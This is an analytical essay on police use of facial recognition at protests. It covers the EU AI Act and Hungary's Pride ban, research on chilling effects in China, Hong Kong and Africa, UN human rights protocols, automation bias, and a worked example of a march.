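Tuesday's search is clearly a later one. The first search is harder to classify because the police did not identify her instantly. But the Act defines real-time identification as identification without "significant delay", and it includes short delays to stop police getting round the ban. Its preamble also mentions "near-live" material. Simon and colleagues cite the Commission's guidelines, which treat identification as real-time unless the delay is long enough that the person has probably left the place, so a search five minutes after filming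 counts as real-time.

The Hungarian police could reply that the AI Act's ban on real-time identification is not meant to prevent this use. Their system compares one still picture at a time, chosen by an officer, whereas London's cameras scan everyone who passes. The Act's preamble gives this argument some support, because it says that remote identification systems are typically used to observe several people at once. But "typically" allows for exceptions, and the Act defines real-time by the delay before identification, not by the number of faces. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are the best available indication of how the Commission understands the Act.

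The campaigners' case is weaker on the facts than on the law. A quick search requires police to have a direct connection to the forensic institute's system during the march. Simon and colleagues infer from the legislation that the police have this connection, but they call this an assumption and had asked the police to confirm it. Article 5 also prohibits using a real-time system, and a law that would permit such use does not show that anyone has used one. The campaigners' strongest point about the Hungarian law is that it contains no procedural safeguards for police operations, so it could not serve as the detailed national law that the Act's exceptions require.

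Banning real-time facial recognition gives a Pride marcher some protection, because police could use it to stop her during the march. But if they only want to fine her, they can wait and run the search after she has gone home.

### Does a petty offence count?

The Act's ban on live facial recognition covers only its use for "law enforcement", which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences. A government could argue that the ban doesn't apply to infractions because they are not crimes. Simon and colleagues answer that Hungary's data protection law treats infraction cases like criminal ones. They also cite a Court of Justice ruling that whether an offence is criminal depends on its nature and penalty as well as its label in national law. Otherwise, a country could avoid the ban by using live facial recognition only for its least serious offences, which would be absurd.

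Arguing that the offence is not criminal would not help the government much even if the argument succeeded, because police would then have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also restricts the use of biometric data. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Euronews (2025) that using facial recognition on the march would clearly breach the Act. A government defending such searches would probably do better to accept that the offence is criminal and argue that police identify people only after they have left the march.

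### What the Commission and the courts did

A Commission spokesperson told Euronews in March 2025 that legality would depend on whether Hungarian police used facial recognition in real time or afterwards. That was correct, but it did little to help people decide whether to march, because they could not know which the police would choose.

Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* describes a letter from campaigners urging the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary, which can bring a member state before the Court of Justice. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, a statement from a network of digital rights groups, warned that inaction could encourage other governments to follow Hungary's example. A year after its campaign began, ECNL reported that Hungary's use of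 facial recognition was still unchallenged. No court is known to have decided whether searches like Hungary's are real-time.

The Commission had some reason for caution, since it would have needed evidence of how the police ran their searches. But it could have asked for that evidence publicly before the march. Simon and colleagues had asked the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to find out how police obtained a direct connection to the system, how long that took and what part the institute's experts played.

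The Act's ban was in force when people marched in Budapest in June 2025, but its rules on penalties did not take effect until 2 August. Each country also decides whether its public authorities can be fined under the Act, so a government may be able to shield its own police from fines.

### What the Act leaves to governments

The AI Act does not determine which protests a government may ban. If Hungarian police had banned Pride without using cameras to enforce the ban, the Act would not have applied, but the marchers would still have lost their right to assemble.

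Governments also decide what is a crime. This power gives them limited scope to expand real-time identification, because they cannot add unauthorised protest to the Act's list of serious offences. Later identification requires only a criminal offence, so a government that criminalised attending a banned march would make it easier to search for everyone who went. Other EU law and the Convention could still restrict such searches, but the AI Act would do little to prevent them.

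The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. Hungary could not easily have relied on this exemption, because its facial recognition system is also used in ordinary criminal and infraction cases, and the government had justified the law as child protection. But a state could give its security service a separate system and treat a demonstration as a national security threat. Protesters would then have to rely on national law and the Convention, and might never learn that anyone had scanned them.

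Governments can also adopt stricter rules than the Act's. A country can refuse to allow any of the exceptions for real-time use, or require a judge's permission for every search made after the event. The Hungarian groups have proposed another such rule, which would limit facial recognition to more serious offences. It would protect people on ordinary days as well as during the march.

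## Whether surveillance keeps people from protesting

Budapest Pride drew a far larger crowd in 2025 than the year before, despite the threat of facial recognition. In China, where police have bought the technology on a much larger scale, there is some evidence that it has reduced unrest. Researchers have also looked for a chilling effect by interviewing activists, surveying the public and running experiments.

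### Unrest and police purchases in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local police in China buy facial recognition after unrest, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. The study covers prefectures, administrative areas usually made up of a city and its surroundings.

They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news articles. It had 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. To track purchases, they matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. This gave them 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in August 2018, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

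When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next three months. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new officers had desk jobs.

This pattern could have another cause. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for software. The researchers therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people protest but presumably doesn't affect what software the police want. Suppose people in two similar cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps them indoors in one of the cities. If police in the other city then buy more facial recognition, the protest is the likely reason.

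The team gave a statistical program 18 measures of the weather and data on whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The program picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Purchases also followed the unrest predicted this way, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because police buy it where there is already trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how places reacted to weather that usually brings more unrest. Without its control variables and a term close to zero, their model is

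unrest = a × weather + b × weather × facial recognition

Here "weather" means how favourable conditions were to unrest, and "facial recognition" means the amount security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter. Both variables, like unrest, are measured in standard deviations from the average. The team estimated *a* at 0.918 and *b* at −0.227. In a place with average facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest therefore adds 0.918 standard deviations of unrest. In a place with facial recognition one standard deviation above average, the same change in weather adds 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, about a quarter less.

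The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools also had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the police result arose only because well-run places buy more technology.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, and it was about three times as likely to start exporting. The title *AI-tocracy* refers to this cycle, in which the technology strengthens the government, whose orders improve the technology.

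### How strong is the evidence?

Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition depended on police decisions. A force that buys it may also arrest more organisers or recruit more informers, and either could explain why favourable weather led to less unrest where police had bought the technology. The researchers found that allowing for past police hiring hardly changed the estimate and that past unrest did not have a similar effect, but they could not test for every form of repression.

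Weather alone did not predict local unrest well, so the program also needed data on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The result for purchases depends partly on how the program randomly divides the data. The published estimates use one division, but across 100 divisions the typical estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison. The basic estimate of the reduction in unrest falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but it is significant at that level when all the control variables are included.

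In the combined result for cameras and facial recognition, places with more of both had more unrest in average weather. This is probably because police buy the most of this technology where unrest is most common, which is the problem the weather method was supposed to avoid.

Only about a quarter of the events counted as unrest were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a leader to step down, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The results were similar for all three types. The average prefecture had 2.4 events every three months, but the standard deviation was 18.5, so a few places had far more events than the others and may have a large influence on the results. News reports also miss events that censors suppress. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities generally do not censor news of local unrest, and that the study's counts closely match those from Radio Free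 Asia, which is outside the Chinese government's control.

The purchase data have gaps too. The researchers identified facial recognition purchases by the seller, so an order for ordinary cameras from a company that sells facial recognition could be counted as one. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, one of China's most heavily policed regions.

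The study gives fairly good evidence that unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, and weaker evidence that buying it reduces unrest. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Even if the purchases did reduce unrest, this may not have been a chilling effect, in which people stay away out of fear. Police may have used the software to find organisers and detain them before a protest, as police did in the Moscow metro.

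### Cameras and algorithms

Newer research on China supports that explanation. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to how many protests a city had.

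Cameras did affect protests at short range. The most heavily watched places had fewer protests within 200 metres, and perhaps slightly more between 200 and 400 metres away. People seem to have moved a short distance instead of giving up. The researchers think facial recognition has a larger effect because it lets the authorities reach organisers before a protest grows.

The city-level finding is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may be stricter in other ways. It is still notable because police tend to buy the technology after unrest, so one would expect cities with more of it to have more protests.

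Others doubt that AI gives autocrats such an advantage. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that its effects depend heavily on a country's institutions and civil society. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that frightened people hide their opinions, so a system that learns from what they say and do will misjudge what they think. Surveillance that scares people into silence could therefore leave a government knowing less about how angry they are.

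### Hong Kong from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong wore masks, hid behind umbrellas and pointed lasers at cameras. That August they cut down "smart" lampposts that they suspected were used to watch them, although the government said the lampposts could not recognise faces. In October the government banned masks at protests. Demonstrations continued for months, so fear of identification seems to have changed how people protested more than whether they did.

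Large protests in Hong Kong ended in 2020, when the government restricted gatherings because of the pandemic and Beijing imposed a national security law. Courts have since jailed opposition politicians under that law for organising an unofficial primary election.

On 16 November 2026 Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, a camera network they launched in 2024. The network had more than 5,000 cameras, according to Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), and The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) gives a target of 60,000 by 2028. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the AI can also monitor crowds and read number plates.

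The police also want to connect cameras in shopping malls, starting with a few by the end of the year. They said this would comply with privacy law. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026) found no public response from the city's privacy commissioner by 8 November.

The police say the technology will help them solve crimes and find missing people, such as elderly people with dementia. They also told a Chinese state newspaper that the network protects national security, according to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026). They promised to have officers review anything the system flagged and to keep personal data for no more than six months. Searches need an inspector's approval, according to *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a Crow's Nest news digest.

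Human review does little to protect a peaceful protester whom the system identifies correctly if the police regard the protest itself as a threat to national security.

The effect of facial recognition on protest in Hong Kong will be hard to measure, because large demonstrations had stopped six years before the police turned it on. If they don't resume, the cameras may have nothing to do with it.

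### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Interviews can show how surveillance changes people's decisions. Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), including opposition politicians, human rights defenders and journalists. All had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The researchers asked how they had found out, what they had changed as a result, and how they reacted when it happened to others.

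Many people described censoring themselves. A Ugandan who appeared on television reported speaking "in parables" after the station's owners asked for a milder tone. People also avoided anyone they thought the state was watching. Some shared information through others instead of posting it themselves. One well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets contained information from people who were afraid to post it.

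The most important effect on protest was the loss of trust. One Zimbabwean activist had stopped organising big demonstrations and instead held small ones with trusted friends, because a stranger might expose the organisers. A movement that recruits only through friends will struggle to hold large protests, even if none of its members gives up.

These accounts are detailed and consistent, but they cannot show how common the effect is, because the researchers chose people who already believed the state was watching them. Suspected informers, rather than software, caused much of the mistrust. People also feared torture or disappearance if they were noticed, which are far worse consequences than protesters face in most democracies. Murray and colleagues expect similar, though perhaps weaker, effects elsewhere. They cite research on British anti-fracking protests, where police filming deterred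 some local supporters, and landowners stopped letting protesters camp after the police contacted the landowners.

*Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 Ugandan climate activists, 11 of whom police had arrested or detained over protests against an oil pipeline. Activists like these are the easiest people for researchers to find. Someone who considered joining the protests but decided not to is much less likely to be among an activist's contacts.

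### What surveys and experiments add

The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises City Hall, surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners about live facial recognition during the Metropolitan Police's early trials. London City Hall's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) presents the panel's report. According to Counter Terror Business, more than 57% found police use acceptable, and about 83% found it acceptable when police were looking for serious offenders. Half thought it would make them feel safer, and over a third worried about their privacy. Younger people and people from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to say they would stay away from events where police used it.

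Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes a survey of 1,000 people in late 2022. Some of them read about a government system that combined facial recognition with other data and could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest. About 41% of this group approved of the system. Support was 33% among people aged 18 to 29 and 51% among those over 60, but it was similar among liberals and conservatives. These figures don't show whether the system would keep people from protesting, because those who oppose it may march anyway and those who support it may never have wanted to march.

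Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, randomly assigned more than 500 students at two Chinese universities to read one of three texts about a campus issue. One text described digital surveillance, another described people spying in person, and the third mentioned no surveillance. Reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to express political views or protest. It also made them expect fewer others to take part, which appeared to be the main reason they were less willing to protest.

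A small fear of surveillance can greatly reduce turnout when people decide whether to protest based on how many others they expect to see there. Suppose 40 of 100 students will protest whatever happens, and the other 60 will go only if they expect a crowd of at least 50. If those 60 hear about cameras and now expect only 45 people, they will stay home, even if none of them is afraid of the cameras.

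In Xu's experiment, in-person spying also damaged students' trust in each other and their belief that the government was legitimate. Digital surveillance damaged both much less. Xu concludes that governments can expand digital surveillance without provoking much resistance. That may be true in mainland China, but it was not true in Hong Kong in 2019, where protesters attacked the lampposts.

Stating an intention in a questionnaire is still very different from deciding whether to go to a march. Better evidence comes from what people actually do online. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) recounts that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after the news in June 2013 that American intelligence was monitoring the internet. But deciding to read an article alone is different from deciding to join a crowd, where there are friends to encourage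 you and some safety in numbers.

### Who stays away?

The evidence on which groups surveillance deters most is mixed. Murray and colleagues think the effect is strongest among people who already feel at odds with the state, which fits the answers of young and minority Londoners. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance tech heightens chilling effects for disabled protestors* argues that disabled people are especially affected, partly because some wear masks and companies now sell software designed to identify masked faces. This is plausible, but the article does not measure the effect.

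By contrast, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that online surveillance did not lead some social groups to censor themselves more than others, even though women, older people and less educated people felt less comfortable overall. Their experiment used a representative sample but was not about protest, where police may treat some groups more harshly than others.

### Counting the people who are missing

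Even a careful count of a march would usually be too imprecise to reveal a chilling effect. For the Hong Kong march of 1 July 2019, the totals from software and from volunteers differed by about 27,000 people. If fear of cameras had kept away one marcher in 20, turnout would have fallen by about 14,000, only about half that difference.

Large crowds do not rule out a chilling effect either. In October 2025, Americans held "No Kings" protests in more than 2,600 places, although many participants worried that the authorities were watching them, according to Biometric Update's *Surveillance shadows No Kings protests*. If facial recognition deterred 10,000 people from joining a march, but anger about it brought 30,000 others, the march would still grow by 20,000. The people who stayed home might be those with the most to lose, such as immigrants without secure status.

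Murray and colleagues argue that this uncertainty favours the police in court. Police can point to arrests, while a chilling effect leaves little evidence beyond people's own statements. In *Glukhin* the European Court accepted that there was a risk of a chilling effect without asking for numbers. That approach seems reasonable when the police are pursuing something trivial, but a court weighing a real threat of violence would need some idea of how many people the cameras deter.

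Police forces that already use live facial recognition at some events could help researchers test whether it keeps people away. They could choose at random, among similar low-risk events, where to announce it. Researchers could then compare attendance and survey people who had considered going. With enough events, this would show an average effect, which can't be measured from attendance at a single event.

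### Deterring violence and deterring protest

Police may want surveillance to deter people, but only violent ones. The studies of China do not show whether the people it deters are violent. Beraja and colleagues' measure of unrest includes demands for a new policy, which are lawful political activity in a democracy. If facial recognition reduced those demands, it curtailed rights that the police are supposed to protect.

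Surveillance that deters only a small share of peaceful protesters can still keep more of them away than attackers, because peaceful protesters are far more numerous. Suppose 10,000 people plan to march and 20 of them intend to attack someone. If cameras keep away half of the attackers and 2% of everyone else, ten attackers and about 200 peaceful marchers stay at home. Preventing ten attacks might justify that if the attacks would have been serious, but the police would need evidence for both deterrence rates. Determined attackers are also likely to wear masks or avoid the cameras, which people who have never planned a crime may not think to do.

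## The United Nations protocol and what it would require of police systems

A court weighing the benefits of police cameras against their chilling effect would need figures that hardly anyone collects. UN human rights bodies instead expect police to justify a technology, and to assess whether it will frighten people away, before using it at a protest. Three UN texts published since 2020 contain most of the detail.

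### Three texts and their legal force

The Human Rights Committee's general comment of 2020 has the most authority, because the Committee monitors the treaty that protects the right of assembly. The comment does not ban facial recognition, but it requires surveillance of protesters to "strictly conform to applicable international standards", including on privacy (quoted in ARTICLE 19's *HR Committee*). The Committee also saw some value in police filming. In a UN Human Rights Committee (2019) debate on the draft, Christof Heyns, who was responsible for the text, proposed saying that body-worn cameras could help hold officers to account.

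The office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was stricter. Its report on technology at assemblies (OHCHR, 2020) recommended that governments never use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants, and called for a moratorium on the technology at peaceful assemblies until the authorities could show that it protected privacy, was accurate enough and did not discriminate. The report's test for targeted surveillance, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights*, requires reasonable suspicion. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, sounded more flexible. The news agency UNB quoted her as opposing facial recognition at peaceful protests "without essential safeguards".

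The most detailed text is the *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights*, which Voule (2024) wrote for police commanders. Clément Voule was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council.

| | OHCHR | Voule |
|---|---|---|
| Recording protesters | Only with concrete signs of serious crime, and under a law with safeguards | Only exceptionally, for a distinct purpose such as investigating a specific offence at the protest |
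| Facial recognition | Never for peaceful participants, with a moratorium until safeguards exist | Never for peaceful participants |
| Permission | Governments should consider requiring it from an independent body | Case by case, with no blanket permission |
| Notice | Publish the suppliers and the accuracy of the tools | Be open with organisers and participants about police plans |
| Deletion | Strict data protection laws | Presume that police will not keep the data |
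| Remedy | Independent oversight | A procedure for protesters to challenge the use of their data and have it deleted |

Only the treaty binds governments, and only those that have ratified it, such as Britain, India, Hungary and the United States. Courts may rely on the Committee's general comment but do not have to follow it. The other two texts are recommendations. A protester could not win a case just by proving that police ignored the protocol, but could cite the protocol as evidence that less intrusive methods were available.

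The Committee went further than its general comment when it reviewed Britain's record in 2024. It recommended that the government end police use of facial recognition at protests, according to the plain-English version in Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 53* (2024). Two years later, the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition near Tommy Robinson's rally.

### Does the protocol protect violent protesters?

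Voule's protocol is unclear about whether police may use facial recognition on violent protesters, the question on which police and campaigners disagree most. One paragraph rules out remotely identifying anyone during a protest, but another forbids using facial recognition on people who are "peacefully participating", which seems to leave police free to use it on someone who throws a bottle.

The two paragraphs are consistent if police may not scan a crowd during a protest but may later search for the face of a violent suspect. That is probably the best reading, because live cameras cannot find one violent person without analysing the faces of peaceful people. However, the protocol does not distinguish live from retrospective searches, so a government could argue that it permits both.

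Voule's toolkit on digital technologies, published two months after the protocol, adds another difficulty because it gives narrower grounds for recording protests. According to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*, the toolkit lets police use technology to estimate a protest's size, density and likely route, but says any decision to record should rest "exclusively on the obligation to ensure accountability". The protocol also accepts recording to investigate crimes by protesters, so campaigners could cite the toolkit to oppose filming of a fight that police had justified under the protocol.

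### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Human Rights Council renewed the Special Rapporteur's mandate for three years in 2025. Voule's successor, Gina Romero, published a report on digital surveillance on 21 April 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* says Romero's report calls for judicial oversight and mandatory prior authorisation. Voule had not specified who should authorise digital tools, though he had wanted judges to authorise undercover operations. Romero also wants governments to prohibit predictive policing and the indiscriminate use of facial recognition.

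The study behind the report drew on testimony from 152 activists, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. Romero worked on the study with Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who had earlier interviewed activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The new study covers far more places but, like the earlier one, relies on activists' own accounts.

In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026), the Special Rapporteur asks governments to assess the combined effect of surveillance systems. This is a useful addition to the earlier tests because a camera, a number-plate reader and a search of social media might each seem a small intrusion, but together they could show who came to a march, how they travelled and whom they met.

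Governments responded cautiously. *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a discussion on 23 June in which participants noted that fast-changing technology often pushes states to adopt broad rules. The EU welcomed the report, but its statement (EEAS, *HRC62*, 2026) referred to the chilling effects of "arbitrary and unlawful surveillance", a phrase that leaves room for surveillance that governments consider lawful. In a statement published by LRWC, lawyers' groups called for a binding international agreement. The Council finished its session on 8 July without one. None of the 28 resolutions listed in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026) is about protests or surveillance, though one requests a study of threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI.

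### Turning the tests into requirements

None of these texts sets a technical standard such as a maximum error rate. The table is one way to apply their principles to police software.

| System | Permitted purpose | What to test first | Other evidence needed before police act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd analysis | Preventing a crush | Counts at real marches, with umbrellas, smoke and poor light | A report from someone on the spot |
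| Forecasts of unrest | Deciding how many officers to have available | Results for peaceful marches as well as violent ones | Specific intelligence about a threat |
| Threat searches | Finding plans for violence | The share of alerts that are real, and the plots missed | Signs that the person means it and could do it |
| Live facial recognition | None on the strict reading, or finding people suspected of planning serious violence | Matches in a packed crowd, for each demographic group | Grounds to stop the person apart from the score |
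| Retrospective facial recognition | Investigating a specific violent offence | Searches with blurred or partly covered faces | Evidence that the person committed the offence |

A protest watchlist should contain only people whom police reasonably suspect of committing or planning serious crimes. Under Voule's rules, police should not profile people for organising or joining earlier protests, watch them for belonging to a group, or use a protest to pursue "broader law enforcement objectives". London's watchlist and Delhi's database were both too broad to meet these rules. Protesters whose faces do not match a watchlist also need protection, because police could use their pictures to create a new one, as Privacy International (2026) warns.

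Voule wants independent tests before police use a technology at a protest, including tests of its effect on vulnerable groups. For facial recognition, that would mean having volunteers walk past the cameras in a tight crowd, with hats and placards, and with some faces covered. The tests would need many volunteers. Even if 300 people from one group walk past without a false alert, the true rate of false alerts for that group could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 5,000 marchers from the group would trigger 50 false alerts.

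For each facial recognition search, police should log the image they searched with, the threshold, the software version, every candidate returned and the officer's decision. Voule requires an auditable record of decisions about digital technology but does not expressly give defendants access to it. The right to a fair trial, in Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is a stronger basis for that access. A defence lawyer would want to know, for example, that the software had ranked the defendant third of five candidates.

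The protocol largely repeats the Committee's limits on dispersing protests, and a single automated alert about a fight cannot meet them. An officer who can see the crowd should confirm the danger before a commander sends in riot police, unless waiting would put lives at risk. Alerts from two programs that analyse the same video do not count as separate evidence.

Voule tells police to debrief after each protest and share what they learn. Police learn of false alarms when they respond to them, but they may never learn of threats the software missed. A force should therefore check a sample of the video and posts that the software did not flag, and compare the software's alerts with injuries, complaints and reports from stewards.

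### Why a human check can fail

Experiments support the French human rights commission's warning that people who are supposed to check a computer's recommendations tend to follow them. Psychologists call this automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, they caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. Aided participants also followed wrong recommendations that their other instruments contradicted. Control room staff who rely on density alerts could make both mistakes, overlooking a crush that the software misses and clearing a street because of a false alarm.

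People comparing faces can also be influenced by an earlier decision. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to judge how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label giving a computer's or a human's supposed decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person. The labels didn't affect how well volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match. The supposed source of the decision made no difference.

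The software also gives people an unusually hard task, because it picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a passport system. Participants made mistakes in more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, though specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. An officer beside a camera van has less time than a passport officer and probably less training than an examiner.

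These were laboratory tasks, and a real officer can ask the person's name. But the officer has to stop the person to ask, and the stop itself is a burden on someone the system has misidentified, as Shaun Thompson found in London.

Voule wants officers to understand a technology's limits, which should help but may not be enough. Before seeing the facial recognition score, officers could also record whether they think the two faces match. Supervisors could slip known wrong matches into training sessions and measure how many each officer accepts. A force that has never measured this does not know how well its officers catch wrong matches.

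### An invented march

Suppose 20,000 people plan to march past an embassy. At the previous march, six men beat people with metal bars. Police know who the men are but cannot find them. The police want to use live facial recognition at two stations, with their standard watchlist of 12,000 people, and crowd-density software on a bridge along the route.

The purpose justifies looking for the six men but not for the other 11,994 people on the list. In a test with volunteers in a packed crowd, the system found 60% of the people it was looking for and produced one false alert for every 5,000 faces. If it scanned everyone on the march, the expected numbers of false alerts would be

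full list: 20,000 ÷ 5,000 = 4

six names: 4 × 6 ÷ 12,000 = 0.002

The second figure assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list. The shorter list almost eliminates the risk of stopping the wrong person, but the cameras would still analyse 20,000 faces. If three of the six men came, the system would find about two of them. If the police announced the cameras and this kept 1% of marchers away, the march would lose 200 people.

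On the strict reading of the protocol, the police cannot use the cameras, however short the list is. On the looser reading, they apply to a judge, who asks why officers at the stations could not carry photographs of the six men instead. The police have no good answer, so the judge refuses permission. The density software meets the protocol's requirements because it identifies nobody and its count at an earlier march was within 10% of a manual count.

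On the day, the software reports 4.5 people per square metre on the bridge and a sudden movement. The commander suspects a fight and considers sending riot police. An officer on the bridge reports that nobody is fighting and that a parked van is blocking half of the exit. The commander stops more people from walking onto the bridge and has the van moved.

An hour later, someone films a man hitting a marcher with a bar. Police now have a specific offence and a picture of the suspect, so they get a judge's permission to search for that one face. The software returns five candidates. Investigators rule out the top one, who was at work, and charge the second after two witnesses recognise him and officers find the bar in his car. His lawyer receives the full search log, including the candidate who ranked above him.

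The police delete the rest of their video after a month but keep a clip of an officer pushing a woman to the ground. She has complained, and Voule wants police to preserve evidence of the use of force for victims and oversight bodies. An independent body should hold such clips because the police have a reason to lose them. At the debriefing, stewards mention dangerous crowding near the stage, an area the cameras did not cover. The police record the crowding as a missed threat and publish it along with the false alarm about the fight.

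### A ban, regulated use or no identification

Amnesty International would prohibit facial recognition altogether. Its submission to Romero, *Impact of digital and AI-assisted surveillance on assembly and association rights* (2026), calls the technology "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". The submission argues that any surveillance technology needs safeguards, but that they are not enough because they cannot prevent every abuse.

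Taken literally, that argument would also rule out batons and powers of arrest, which police sometimes abuse despite the rules, but it is stronger for facial recognition because the abuse is so hard to see. Bystanders can film a baton charge, but nobody in a crowd can tell whose picture is on a watchlist or whether police will later search video of the march. A ban is also easier to enforce than a limit on watchlists, since anyone can photograph a camera van parked beside a march.

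ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights*, a response to the *Glukhin* ruling, calls for a moratorium on these technologies "until proper human rights safeguards are put in place", much as OHCHR did. This is less than a permanent ban, because police could in principle end the moratorium by meeting its conditions. INCLO's *Summary of Joint Submission for UNSR Report on Surveillance and Protest* (2025), from a network of civil liberties groups, similarly asks governments for impact assessments, independent oversight, bias mitigation, remedies and limits on intrusive technologies.

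Police leaders want to keep the technology, subject to rules, and some regulators, such as Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, seem to accept that this is possible. The strongest example for the police position is someone like the man with the metal bar, whose victims also have rights. A complete ban would prevent police from searching for his face even after the attack. Such searches also identified suspects after the 2024 English riots, and officers probably would not have found all of them through witnesses or public appeals.

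The case for live scanning at protests is weaker than the case for retrospective searches. Neither London's deployment nor Delhi's is known to have stopped an attack. If the police want only to find violent people, they should be willing to accept a short watchlist and a judge's permission. Until they do, a ban on live scanning at protests would take away little that they have shown to be useful. A ban on all retrospective searches would do more harm to victims of violence, and a judge can at least examine each search request.

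Crowd-safety software that identifies nobody is compatible with either position, and Biometric Update reports that the UN toolkit accepts it. It would help with a crowded bridge but not with an attacker, and it still needs cameras. Researchers who observed Extinction Rebellion protests in The Hague class image recording with facial recognition among the more intrusive technologies in Big Data & Society (2025). A camera that sends only a number to the control room would protect marchers better, because police could not search the video later. But it would leave no pictures of the man with the bar, or of the officer who pushed the woman.
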